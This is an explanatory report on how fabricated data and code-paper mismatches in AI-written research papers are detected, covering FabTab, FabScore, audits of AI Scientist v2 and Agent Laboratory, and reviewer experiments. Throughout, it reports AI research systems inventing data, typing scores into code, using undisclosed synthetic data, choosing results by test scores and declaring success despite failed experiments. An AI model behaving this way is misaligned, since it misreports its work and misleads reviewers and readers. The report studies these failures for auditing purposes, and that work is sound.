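In computing research, most of the evidence is in tables. For *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) built a collection of papers called FabTab to study whether anyone can recognise invented tables. It contains 1,215 human-written papers on language technology and 1,173 that OpenAI's models wrote without running any experiments (976 by GPT-4o and 197 by the newer GPT-5.2).

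The researchers tested only three humans, all doctoral students in computer science, who judged 25 real and 25 invented tables without the surrounding papers. Their *area under the curve* was 0.66. This is the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen invented table more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The students did somewhat better than chance, but three people are too few to say much about reviewers in general.

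Huang and colleagues expected the titles, column headings and row labels of an AI-generated table to be more convincing than its numbers. A language model can imitate titles and labels from thousands of published papers, but the numbers in a real table come from measurements and are harder to imitate.

To measure the mismatch, they first replace every number in a table with a placeholder and have a second language model calculate how predictable the remaining text is. They then do the same for the numbers alone, one digit at a time. They measure predictability as *perplexity*, which is 2 if the model gives every correct next symbol a probability of one in two, and 10 if it gives each a probability of one in ten. A table with conventional text and unusual numbers has a low perplexity for the text and a high one for the numbers. The mismatch score is the difference between the two perplexities,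 on a compressed scale.

Numbers also repeated more often in the invented tables, and columns more often rose or fell steadily from top to bottom. Real tables more often contained arithmetic relations, such as a third column that gives the difference between the first two.

A classifier that combined all these features caught 93.3 per cent of GPT-4o's papers, with false alarms on 5.4 per cent of human ones. The study presents the mismatch as its key signal, but in its appendix the mismatch alone, with GPT-2 as the second language model, caught only 14.4 per cent of the invented papers at a similar rate of false alarms. The shape of the tables alone, such as the number of rows and columns, caught 85.1 per cent. The classifier may therefore have learned mostly how GPT-4o lays out a table when given this particular prompt.

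Its results with GPT-5.2 support this suspicion. Without retraining, the same classifier caught only 21.8 per cent of that model's papers. Huang and colleagues had set the threshold to flag about 5 per cent of genuine papers, so if 1 per cent of submissions contained invented data of this kind, about one flag in 25 would be correct. They also ran the classifier on 1,469 papers from the ACL conferences of 2024 and 2025, and it flagged 17. At that threshold, it would be expected to flag about 73 even if every paper were genuine, so the 17 flags are no evidence that any of these papers contains invented data.

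Older checks look for impossible arithmetic. The GRIM test, for example, uses the fact that an average of whole numbers must be a whole number divided by the number of people. If 28 people give whole-number ratings from 1 to 7, the average can be 3.46 or 3.50 but not 3.48. Such tests can catch averages that a model writes straight into a table, but they would not catch data made by a method like that of Taloni's team, where the model first creates a record for every patient and a program then calculates the averages correctly.

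### What AI adds to human fabrication

People fabricated data long before language models existed, and reviewers often missed it. Hartung and colleagues cite surveys in which between 2 and 4 per cent of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data or results. They also cite a survey of 20,621 published articles that found inappropriately reused images in 3.8 per cent, and an automated search of 760,000 articles that found fraudulent images in 0.6 per cent. All these images had passed whatever review the journals provided. But as with GPTZero's list of citations, nobody knows how many other such images reviewers stopped.

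None of the image experiments showed judges both human and AI forgeries, so they do not establish that AI forgeries are harder to notice, but there is good reason to expect it. Someone who edits a photograph by hand usually copies part of an existing picture and leaves a duplicated region or an unnatural straight line. Rossner says AI-generated images lack these hallmarks. The surveys of human fraud found their cases largely by searching for reuse, and the same search would miss a picture that a model created from scratch.

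The ease of making fakes also affects their quality. A forger who can produce an image in seconds can make a hundred and submit the most convincing, or run a data set through every known screening test and ask for corrections until it passes. A dishonest statistician could always do this by hand, but few forgers had the skill or patience.

Many of the researchers quoted here recommend that journals require original data. Besford's team wants authors to publish the files that their instruments create, and Luo's wants uncropped images. This would help with forgeries like the first Taloni data set, which an analyst could expose with a simple script. But a model can also invent raw data, as the second Taloni study showed. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* reports that language models, when asked, wrote code within minutes to manipulate diffraction measurements and smooth battery test results.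 Rossner therefore thinks that institutions should store the data themselves, where nobody can alter or delete it. An institution would still have to make sure that the files came from the instrument.

A person who fabricates data also normally knows that the data are false. The FabTab prompt told the model to find a gap in the literature and write a complete, academically rigorous paper with tables of results. It did not ask for false data, but the model had run no experiment, so it made the numbers up. Huang and colleagues knew this because they had designed the process. A researcher who gives an AI system a whole project may receive the same kind of table and submit it in good faith. In that case, an editor who looks for signs of dishonesty in the author will not find any.

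## Code that does not do what the paper says: audits of AI research systems

The models that wrote FabTab's invented tables had run no experiments. Systems that do run experiments can still mislead, because their code may differ from the method the paper describes. The numbers then come from a real computation, but not the one described, and a reviewer who sees only the manuscript cannot compare the code with the description.

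### A data set that fails to load

Suppose an AI system is testing a method for predicting which patients will return to hospital, and its program contains these lines of Python:

```python
try:
    patients = load_table("data/admissions.csv")
except FileNotFoundError:
    patients = make_synthetic_patients(5000)
```

The first two lines load the hospital's records, and the last two generate 5,000 synthetic patients if the file is missing. Programmers write fallbacks like this so that they can test the rest of a program before the data arrive. Here, the file is in a different folder, so the program trains on the synthetic patients without printing a warning and reports an accuracy of 94 per cent. The accuracy is high because the synthetic patients follow a simple rule. The system then writes the paper from its original plan and the results file, and reports 94 per cent accuracy on hospital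 records.

Nothing in the manuscript contradicts this claim. A reviewer who reruns the program may be falsely reassured, because the file is still missing and she gets 94 per cent again. To find the error, she would have to read these lines and work out which branch ran, or delete the fallback and see the program stop with an error. Neither takes much expertise, but she needs the code and has to look in the right place.

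This example is invented, but *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, describes a similar case in a paper from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the main author. That paper claimed an improvement of 15 to 30 per cent over earlier methods on real data. Its code never made that comparison on any real data set. Someone, presumably the AI system, had typed the scores into the program as constants, and a comment in the code mentioned "creating synthetic data" for demonstration.

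The way a research system selects its programs can encourage such faults. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a published paper with its code and tries to improve on the method. The system marks any program that produces a results file as free of bugs. The hospital program would pass this check, while a safer version that stopped when it could not find the data would fail.

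Jr. AI Scientist then revises the method for up to 50 rounds, until it beats the original. If none of the revisions helps but each has a 5 per cent chance of beating the original by luck, the chance that at least one of 50 does so is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. The risks that Miyai and colleagues report from developing the system include mistakes in interpreting results and the difficulty of detecting fabricated descriptions.

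Other evidence also suggests that these systems tend to finish the paper whether or not the research worked. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes giving AI agents four research projects, three of which failed. The agents drifted from the planned method when it proved difficult, and declared success despite obvious failures. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark that puts AI systems in dilemmas about research integrity, in which 34.2 per cent of 231 runs ended in failure or flawed output.

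### Other ways that paper and program differ

A program can depart from the paper at any stage, from loading the data to choosing which results to report.

| Fault | What happens | Where a reviewer could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed metric | The paper promises one measure of success and the program calculates another | Code |
| Dropped baseline | The paper compares the method with an older one that the program never ran | Code and logs |
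| Test data used in training | The program learns from the examples that later measure its accuracy | Code |
| Only the best run reported | The system tries several versions and describes the winner | Logs |
| Simulated result | The program starts from a success rate of 0.85 and adds random noise, and the paper reports 85.5 per cent | Code |
| Different software | The paper describes a standard particle-physics simulation, and the program fits a simple formula to labels it made itself | Code |
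| Altered number | The paper reports a gain of about 10 percentage points, and the stored result is 2.2 | Results file |

The simulated result and the altered number are real cases from Chen and colleagues. The particle-physics case comes from *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026), which describes a system that checks the numbers in its tables against the experiment's output. Such a check should catch the altered number, but it would miss the wrong simulator because the system does not verify the text's description of the method.

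Reporting only the best run can mislead readers even if every number is genuine. Suppose five programs are each 70 per cent accurate in the long run, and a system tests each on 100 examples. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the five will score about 75 per cent on average. Readers can allow for this only if they know that the system tested all five.

### The first AI Scientist

Some of these faults were once easier to see. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana.ai released the AI Scientist, a program that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) asked the program to find ways to reduce the energy use of recommendation software. Five of the 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. According to a summary by Liu and colleagues, four of the seven finished manuscripts contained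 wrong or invented numbers.

A careful reader could have caught several faults without seeing the code, though not necessarily the invented numbers. One experiment was meant to save energy, but the system reported better accuracy while using more computing power. Manuscripts had missing figures, repeated sections and the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Beel and colleagues compared the work to that of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. However, they thought a reviewer who only skimmed it might not realise a machine had written it.

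### An audit of two systems

In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) audited Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2, the successor to Sakana's first system, for faults that do not show in the finished paper. Both systems are open-source and can take a project from an idea to a finished paper. (This is not the Luo whose team altered biomedical images.)

The researchers invented a task that could not have appeared in the underlying language models' training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. The rule might require exactly three triangles, a red shape in fourth place and an even number of squares. The systems had to develop a method for predicting the label and write a paper about it. Because the researchers controlled the data, they could test separately for four faults, which they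 call pitfalls.

The first was choosing convenient benchmarks, the data sets on which a method is tested. The systems had to pick four benchmarks from a list of 20. The detailed counts are in an earlier version of the study, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4 per cent of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 picked evenly from all levels of difficulty, but when the instructions also gave the best previous score on each benchmark, the share of its picks from the easiest group rose from 18.0 to 47.1 per cent.

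The second was data leakage, or training on the test data. To detect it, the researchers secretly reversed 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels. A program that has learned the rule perfectly will be marked wrong on the reversed labels, so it should score about 80 or 70 per cent. A much higher score would suggest that it was trained on the test labels.

Neither system was caught training on the test labels, but the AI Scientist v2 reported an accuracy of 100 per cent in three of its 20 runs and 97.48 per cent in a fourth. In these runs and one other, it had used only part of the data or had made up its own, and the papers sometimes did not say so. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. In one of these runs, it recorded in its logs that made-up data would allow faster training or prototyping. The accuracy reported for that run was 66 per cent,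 below the expected limit of 70, so a reader could not have spotted the problem from that figure.

The third pitfall was misusing metrics. The researchers supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the test data so that one would give better scores. The systems did not consistently choose the higher-scoring one. But Agent Laboratory reported only the first-listed measure in all 20 runs in which the two were listed in one particular order, and the AI Scientist v2 replaced both with other measures in 16 of 40 runs. Readers may not care whether this was deliberate, since the paper still lacks the promised measurement.

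The fourth was *post hoc selection*, or choosing what to report after seeing how each candidate did on the test data. The researchers took five candidate experiments, ranked by their training and validation results, and reversed the order of their test scores. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before. But the AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the candidate with the worst training and validation results to choosing it in 49 per cent of trials, and Agent Laboratory went from 1 to 10 per cent. Both systems had this fault by design, because they gave test scores to the component that picks the winner.

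### Auditing the paper alone, or the paper with its logs and code

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could find these faults. They collected equal numbers of faulty and sound projects, and added a fifth category for projects that replaced, altered, sampled or invented data without clearly saying so. The biased choice of benchmarks and the post hoc selection had occurred naturally, while the researchers inserted the data leakage and metric misuse themselves. The fifth category contained both natural and inserted cases.

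The auditor was a language model, which in the 2025 version was a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It received the task, rules for detecting one particular fault, and either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 53.7% | 81.5% |
| F1 score | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Faulty projects flagged (calculated) | about 33% | about 79% |
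| Sound projects flagged (calculated) | about 26% | about 16% |

Half the projects were faulty, so an auditor who guessed would be right half the time. The F1 score combines detection sensitivity and precision. Given the even split, the share of correct verdicts and the F1 score together determine the last two rows, provided that both summarise all the cases pooled together. In those rows, the auditor with only the paper flagged about a quarter of the sound projects and not many more of the faulty ones, so it was not simply approving everything.

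The 2025 version used four faults, with 200 projects for each, and reported lower overall accuracy, 51.4 per cent without the logs and code and 74.0 per cent with them. It also gives results for each fault. Each cell shows the share of faulty projects flagged, followed by the share of sound projects flagged.

| Fault, 2025 version | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Convenient benchmarks | 67% / 52% | 87% / 42% |
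| Test data used in training | 47% / 56% | 83% / 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% / 44% | 76% / 29% |
| Post hoc selection | 32% / 25% | 67% / 27% |

The logs and code helped most in detecting test data used in training, which leaves a definite trace in the program. They helped less in assessing whether benchmarks were suitable, which is a matter of judgement, and the auditor still wrongly flagged 42 per cent of sound projects on this point.

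### What a model's score implies for human reviewers

No human reviewers took part in this test, so the 53.7 per cent does not measure how well people do. But part of the result should apply to them too. To create cases of data leakage for the 2025 version, Luo and colleagues changed the code so that the training data included the test data, then altered the logs to match. They do not mention changing the papers. If the papers stayed the same, nothing in them distinguished the faulty projects from the sound ones, and even an expert reading only the papers could not have done better than chance.

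The argument is weaker for faults that arose naturally, because they can leave clues. An experienced reviewer might well question a perfect score on a task where the best previous result was 80 per cent. Even if Gemini failed to use such clues, people might still notice them.

The 81.5 per cent is an even less reliable guide to human performance. The model had instructions for finding a particular fault and could read the whole record, whereas a volunteer reviewer with limited time might never open the logs. But an expert or a newer model might judge the evidence better than Gemini did. Luo and colleagues warn that their auditor may miss faults it has no rules for. Miyai and colleagues add that the two audited systems lacked modern coding agents, so the faults may have become more or less common since.

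### A claim-by-claim check of 144 papers

Chen and colleagues used a coding agent, a language model that can read and run programs, to check 6,978 claims in 144 AI-generated papers. Their method, FabScore, lists the numerical results and figure labels in a paper, then looks for the code behind each one. If reading the code is not enough to check a claim, the agent runs the experiment. It confirmed 50.0 per cent of the claims, contradicted 21.2 per cent and could not verify the remaining 28.8 per cent.

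They call every contradiction a fabrication, including wrongly implemented formulas and ordinary bugs as well as invented data. Most of the contradictions (1,174 of 1,479) arose because the program did not carry out the described experiment. In 44.6 per cent of these, simulated or typed-in values replaced part of the experiment. Another 206 were reported results that differed from the program's output, usually because the paper did not match its own stored logs. The remaining 99 concerned the data, and in about two thirds of those, made-up data replaced the real data the paper described.

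| Source of papers | Papers | Claims confirmed | Claims contradicted | Claims not verifiable | Papers with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 82.5% | 13.9% | 3.6% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 41.7% | 50.9% | 7.4% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 19.8% | 11.7% | 68.5% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 30.0% | 53.6% | 16.5% | 81.5% |
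| FARS (2026) | 30 | 97.9% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 10.0% |

FabScore found far fewer contradicted claims in the accepted conference papers than in the rejected ones, but it left more than two thirds of the claims in the accepted papers unverified, often because the relevant code was missing or incomplete. Among the claims it could settle, it contradicted 37 per cent in the accepted papers and 64 per cent in the rejected ones. Omitting code can therefore reduce the number of contradicted claims found in a paper, so a journal that used this measure would need to treat missing code as a separate problem.

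FARS, the newest system, did far better than the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that its more advanced models and more elaborate design may explain this. The systems also attempted different kinds of research, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from better models.

Six AI researchers checked the problems FabScore flagged in 30 of the papers, with two people judging each one. They confirmed 142 of 144 (98.6 per cent precision). The reviewers could see FabScore's explanations, which may have influenced them, but a problem such as a score typed into the code is easy to confirm once someone points to the line.

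Nobody searched the 30 papers for contradictions that FabScore had missed, so the study does not show what share of them it detects. The 142 confirmed cases came from a version that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A version that used OpenAI's Codex produced more false positives on the same papers, but it also found 270 confirmed cases. If both versions divided the papers into claims in the same way, the papers contained at least 270 contradictions, and the Claude Code version found at most 53 per cent of them. In that case, the overall rate of 21.2 per cent, which also came from the Claude Code version, is probably too low.

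FabScore identified 1,027 contradicted claims in the Agents4Science papers, but the conference's AI reviewers raised concerns about only 142 of them (13.8 per cent). For experiments that the code did not carry out as described, the share was 10.2 per cent. Of the 49 reviews that raised a relevant concern, about 63 per cent had noticed a contradiction within the paper, and only two had noticed a mismatch with the code. The reviewers seem to have missed most of these faults because they did not examine the code.

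### People who read the paper and people who read the code

None of these audits planted silent changes in AI-written research code and counted how many a human reviewer found. The closest evidence comes from *CodeScientist* (2025), which describes a system that ran 250 experiments on 50 ideas and put forward 19 discoveries. Three outside reviewers read the papers, and at least two judged each of 13 discoveries minimally sound and new. An internal reviewer then examined the code and logs, repeated experiments, and rejected seven of the 13.

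By a rough estimate, the outside reviewers caught at most 46 per cent of the faulty discoveries. They approved seven discoveries that failed the closer check and turned down six others. If all six had serious faults, the reviewers stopped six of 13 faulty discoveries. The share is lower if they turned down some of the six only for lack of novelty.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of reading the code. Some of the seven failed because the result disappeared when the internal reviewer repeated the experiment with more samples, and the code may have been correct in those cases. There was also only one internal reviewer, who worked on the project and knew where its weak points were likely to be. A journal reviewer with the same files might find fewer problems.

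There is also no human rate to compare with the 21.2 per cent, because neither Luo and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues ran the same checks on papers by human authors. Luo and colleagues point out that all four of their pitfalls have long occurred in human research, and people leave fallbacks in their programs too.

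## AI-written papers in ordinary peer review

In the audits of AI-written code, automated checkers found most of the faults. To learn how human reviewers would treat AI-written papers, the developers of the AI Scientist v2 submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR in 2025, with the consent of the conference and the workshop's organisers. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *The AI Scientist-v2* and reprint the most successful paper with their comments in the margins.

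The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects negative results and ideas that failed in practice. It received 43 submissions, including these three. The reviewers knew that some papers might be AI-generated but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, where 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold. Its average of 6.33 put it in roughly the top 45 per cent of submissions. The other two scored too low to be accepted.

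The team had agreed beforehand to withdraw any paper that passed review, so the organisers never made a final decision on the one that did. Sakana AI conceded in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the organisers could in theory have rejected it. Lu, Lu and colleagues reported in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026) that the organisers thought they would almost certainly have accepted it.

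### What one acceptance is worth

The system had proposed about 40 ideas, and the team chose three. They ran the whole process several times for each idea and submitted the best manuscript from each set. Lu and colleagues explain that the team also considered whether the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. Nobody edited the text, code or results, but the reviewers saw only work that people had already read and checked, including its code.

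One acceptance out of three is therefore not the system's success rate. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to find out only whether it could produce at least one paper that passed. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. If each of the three papers had a 30 per cent chance of acceptance, at least one would get in about two times out of three (1 − 0.7³). Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, considers the accepted paper mediocre, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*.

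### What the reviewers did not mention

The paper is about *compositional generalisation*, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a network that has learned from "3+4" and "7\*2" should also work out "3\*4". The AI system trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, on simple arithmetic. The system also added a penalty for large changes from one step to the next. This was meant to help the network with unfamiliar expressions but, according to the paper, it did not.

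The team inspected the manuscript and the code and found the following faults, among others.

| Fault | Where a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|
| The text gives the basic network's accuracy as about 84 per cent, but the graph it refers to stops at about 40 | Main text |
| A caption describes falling accuracy beside a graph of rising error | Main text |
| The paper credits the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 article | Main text |
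| The text says that an added attention mechanism made little difference, but the graph shows it reaching 100 per cent accuracy, far above the basic network | Appendix |
| The formula applies the penalty to one part of the network, but the program applied it to another | Code |
| The paper describes the test expressions as unseen, but the training and test sets overlapped by about 57 per cent | Code |

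Two of the three reviewers allowed the team to publish their reviews. Neither those reviews nor the team's summary of all three mentions any of these faults. The reviewers instead asked for a better explanation of why the penalty should work, tests on other kinds of network, and tasks beyond arithmetic.

The overlap is the most serious fault because it affects the paper's main conclusion. If 57 per cent of the 200 test expressions also appeared in training, the network had already seen 114 of them and only 86 were new. A network that had memorised the 114 would need to solve only 54 of the 86 new ones, or 63 per cent, to score 84 per cent overall. The overlap would also hide much of any benefit from the penalty. If the penalty raised accuracy on new expressions by 10 percentage points, the overall score would rise by only about 4. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether the penalty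 helps with unfamiliar expressions.

A reviewer could not have measured the overlap without the code or data, but the manuscript contained a clue. It gives "3+4" and "7\*2" as examples and describes a training set of 1,000 randomly generated expressions. Two single digits combined by addition, subtraction or multiplication allow only 300 expressions. The actual expressions must have been more varied, because otherwise the overlap would have been even larger. But a reviewer who did this calculation would have had good reason to ask how the system kept the two sets apart.

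The reviews contain fewer signs of the misplaced penalty. An LSTM first turns each symbol into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and then updates a running summary of everything it has read so far, called its hidden state. The paper's formula penalises changes in the hidden state, but the program penalised differences between the embeddings of neighbouring symbols. One of the published reviews repeats the paper's description in its summary, and all the reviewers asked why penalising changes in the hidden state should help.

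Anyone who compared the text with the graphs, however, could have noticed the contradictions between them. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 probably did not read the appendix closely. That reviewer objected that the paper tested only an LSTM and suggested trying networks that use attention, but the appendix compares the LSTM with a simpler network and with a version that includes attention. This is also where the text contradicts the graph. One of the reviewers who gave a 6 wrote only two paragraphs and chose a confidence level that means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

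The workshop's interest in negative results may also have made the faults easier to miss. In the orthopaedic experiment by Emerson and colleagues, reviewers found more errors when a trial showed no difference between treatments. Reviewers at a workshop that invites negative results have less reason to be suspicious of them, although a broken program can easily make a good idea look like a failure.

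The reviewers may still have reached the right verdict despite missing these faults. Yamada and colleagues knew about all of them and still considered the paper technically sound and a borderline accept for the workshop, though not good enough for the main conference. Their system wrote the paper, so they had an interest in that conclusion, but they also published the evidence against it.

The experiment does not show what fraction of the paper's errors the reviewers detected, because nobody had a complete list of them. It also offers no comparison with human-written papers, because nobody reported a similar inspection of the code behind the other 40 submissions. The team had chosen papers partly on whether the code matched the idea, but this filter evidently let serious faults through, since the misplaced penalty and the overlap were still there when the reviewers received the paper. Lu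 and colleagues list incorrect implementations, errors in experiments and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures.

### Recognising who wrote the text

The workshop reviewers knew they might receive an AI-generated paper. Other studies have asked reviewers whether they could recognise one. These studies measure whether reviewers can detect AI authorship, not whether they notice errors.

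*Artificial Intelligence as Author* (Sharma, 2025), a summary for the ear, nose and throat magazine *ENTtoday*, describes a study in which Öztürk and colleagues had GPT-4o invent records for nearly 1,000 people who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital, analyse them, and write a manuscript of about 1,500 words on what predicted survival. Fourteen experienced journal reviewers assessed the manuscript, first as editors and then as peer reviewers.

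| Decision | As editor | As peer reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 6 | 6 |
| Send to review | 6 | – |
| Major revisions | – | 4 |
| Accept after minor revisions | – | 4 |
| Accept outright | 2 | 0 |

Only three of the 14 reviewers (21 per cent) said they had recognised the manuscript as AI-generated. All 14 had been told in advance that this was possible, so reviewers without a warning might do worse. With so few reviewers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 50 per cent. The summary mentions no human-written manuscript for comparison, so we have no false-alarm rate and can't tell whether the three were perceptive or simply inclined to suspect AI.

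The reviewers' decisions are arguably more informative than the hit rate, because the manuscript had a fatal flaw. None of the patients existed, yet eight of the 14 reviewers recommended revision or acceptance. The six who recommended rejection may have done so because of other weaknesses, without noticing that the data were false. The reviewers who recognised AI authorship mentioned formulaic phrases, repetition, a superficial discussion and unusual formatting of the statistics. Only the formatting concerns the results, and it does not show that the data are invented.

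Reviewers did better in a larger experiment at a 2023 conference on decision-making. *Evaluating science* (Shcherbiak, Habibnia and colleagues, 2024) used 305 abstracts by researchers and 20 that ChatGPT had written about studies that never took place. The 217 human reviewers agreed to read four abstracts each instead of three, knowing that one would be AI-generated. They rated how likely each abstract was to be AI-generated on a scale from 0 to 10, and gave the AI-generated ones about 4 points more than the human ones.

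Because the reviewers gave ratings and not yes-or-no answers, these averages do not translate into a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. An editor who treated every rating above 5 as a judgment that AI wrote the abstract would get different rates from one who required at least 8. Reviewers also disagreed, with a correlation of only 0.33 between two reviewers' ratings of AI authorship for the same abstract.

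The task was easier than ordinary reviewing in one important way, because a reviewer who knows that one of four abstracts is AI-generated can compare them and look for the odd one out. The AI-generated abstracts came from GPT-3.5, which was already dated when the study appeared. Shcherbiak and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, as evidence that people can generally tell AI-generated scientific text from human writing. Öztürk's result with a newer model and a whole manuscript is a reason to be more cautious about that claim.

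The reviewers also rated the quality of the research about 2.8 points lower out of 10 for the AI-generated abstracts than for the human ones. They may have noticed weaknesses in the invented studies, or marked abstracts down because they suspected a machine had written them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every AI-generated abstract described an invented study and every human one described real research. A reviewer who recognised that an abstract was AI-generated had therefore in effect also recognised the fabrication, which isn't the case in ordinary peer review.

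GPT-4, given the same questions, rated the two kinds of abstract almost equally on authorship and quality. A detector of AI-written text sold by GPTZero, the company whose software found the faulty NeurIPS citations, told the two kinds apart better than the human reviewers did.

### Reviewers who had worked on the same question

Ordinary reviewers spend a few hours on a question that the authors may have studied for months. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoided this difference by giving AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asking researchers who had written those submissions to review the results. They call this a *shadow evaluation*, because the agent works on the same question as the researchers without seeing their answer.

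They chose this design partly because they consider blind peer review a poor test of AI research. A developer can submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted. The decisions also depend heavily on who reviews a paper. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees assess the same submissions, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

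The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers.

| | Paper on personas | Paper on tabular models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
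| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The second question concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. These models can become less accurate when new data differ from the data they were trained on, and nobody may notice until the correct answers arrive. The researchers wanted a warning system that used the model's internal workings. The agent tried a handful of internal signals, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this reasoning a "proof by example".

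Nguyen had tried such signals himself and agreed that they don't work, but he still rejected the agent's argument for that conclusion. A less careful expert might have accepted the argument because the conclusion seemed right. Nguyen's experience also helped him recognise that the agent's alternative warning system was either identical to one published method or part of another. The main text and the appendix described two different procedures, and he asked which one had produced the results.

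The first question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality by changing its internal weights. The agent trained models to be, for example, more cheerful or more formal, and measured the change mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. David Africa, one of the researchers who had set the question, objected that this could be circular. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so its score may rise even if nothing else about its behaviour has changed. He also said the agent should have compared its weight changes with those produced by training on ordinary instructions, as well as with random ones.

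The agent reported that it had failed to make its models misbehave in ways other researchers had observed. Africa attributed the failure largely to the agent's small, home-made training texts, because these behaviours are hard to produce even under good conditions. A reviewer without experience of this difficulty might have taken the failure as a finding about the models.

But much of what the two researchers noticed did not require months of work on the question. The agents' separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished manuscript, raised several of the same objections. It pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed measures did not rule out others, questioned whether a fixed word list measured what it was meant to, and noticed that the agent had chosen conveniently distinct traits. The human experts' advantage was partly that they recognised which faults were fatal, whereas the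 AI reviewer listed them next to many trivial complaints.

The AI reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round of review. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this does not show it can tell good papers from bad ones, since both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record. One of the outside review tools recommended accepting early drafts.

The human reviewers' judgments call for the same caution, because both reviewers knew that AI agents had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa remarked that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's paper, though he said he would leave that comment out of a real review. Both reviewers were also co-authors of the study. They may have been stricter than they would have been with a human author, but the flaws they describe are specific enough for other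 experts to assess.

These papers also had different faults from those in the code audits. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a better result. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent, which was instructed to check, caught the error before the final draft. The reviewers objected mainly to weak experiments and to conclusions that went beyond the evidence, both of which a reader can find in a manuscript. Their success is therefore weak evidence that they would have noticed a program that did not match its description.

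## Reviewers who were given the code and logs: the FARS study of 2026

Reviewers cannot tell from a manuscript alone whether a program does what the paper says, so an obvious remedy is to give them the program. In spring 2026 the company Analemma tried this on a large scale. It asked volunteers to review 166 short machine learning papers written by its Fully Automated Research System (FARS), with access to the code, experiment logs and raw outputs.

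FARS uses separate AI agents to propose an idea, plan the work, run the experiments and write the paper. It ran for 417 hours at a cost of about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper. Analemma published every paper the system completed, whereas the developers of the AI Scientist v2 picked out the best ones for their workshop. But before FARS finishes a paper, it checks the references and compares the numbers with the stored results, so the reviewers saw only the faults that remained after these checks.

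### What the volunteers had to do

Analemma selected 88 of the 583 people who applied, and 55 of them wrote at least one review. Most of the 88 were doctoral students. All had reviewed papers before, and 72 had reviewed more than 20. Reviewers chose papers from their own fields, and each paper had at most three reviewers. The company discarded two reviews, one because it duplicated a review of a different paper and the other because it discussed a paper that FARS had not written. This left 282 reviews of 140 papers.

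The review form followed the ICLR conference's, with ratings from 0 to 10 in steps of two and 6 as the threshold for acceptance. It also included an integrity audit, in which reviewers had to check the paper's claims against its files and look for eight kinds of failure. The instructions distinguished violations, such as a reported result that contradicts the logs, from ordinary weaknesses, such as testing a method on too few data sets. A misspelt author's name in a reference to a real paper did not count as a violation.

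Analemma built the system, wrote the review standard, chose the reviewers and analysed the results, and it acknowledges that this was not independent peer review. Reviewers reported using a language model for 210 of the 282 reviews (74.5 per cent), mostly to polish or summarise text.

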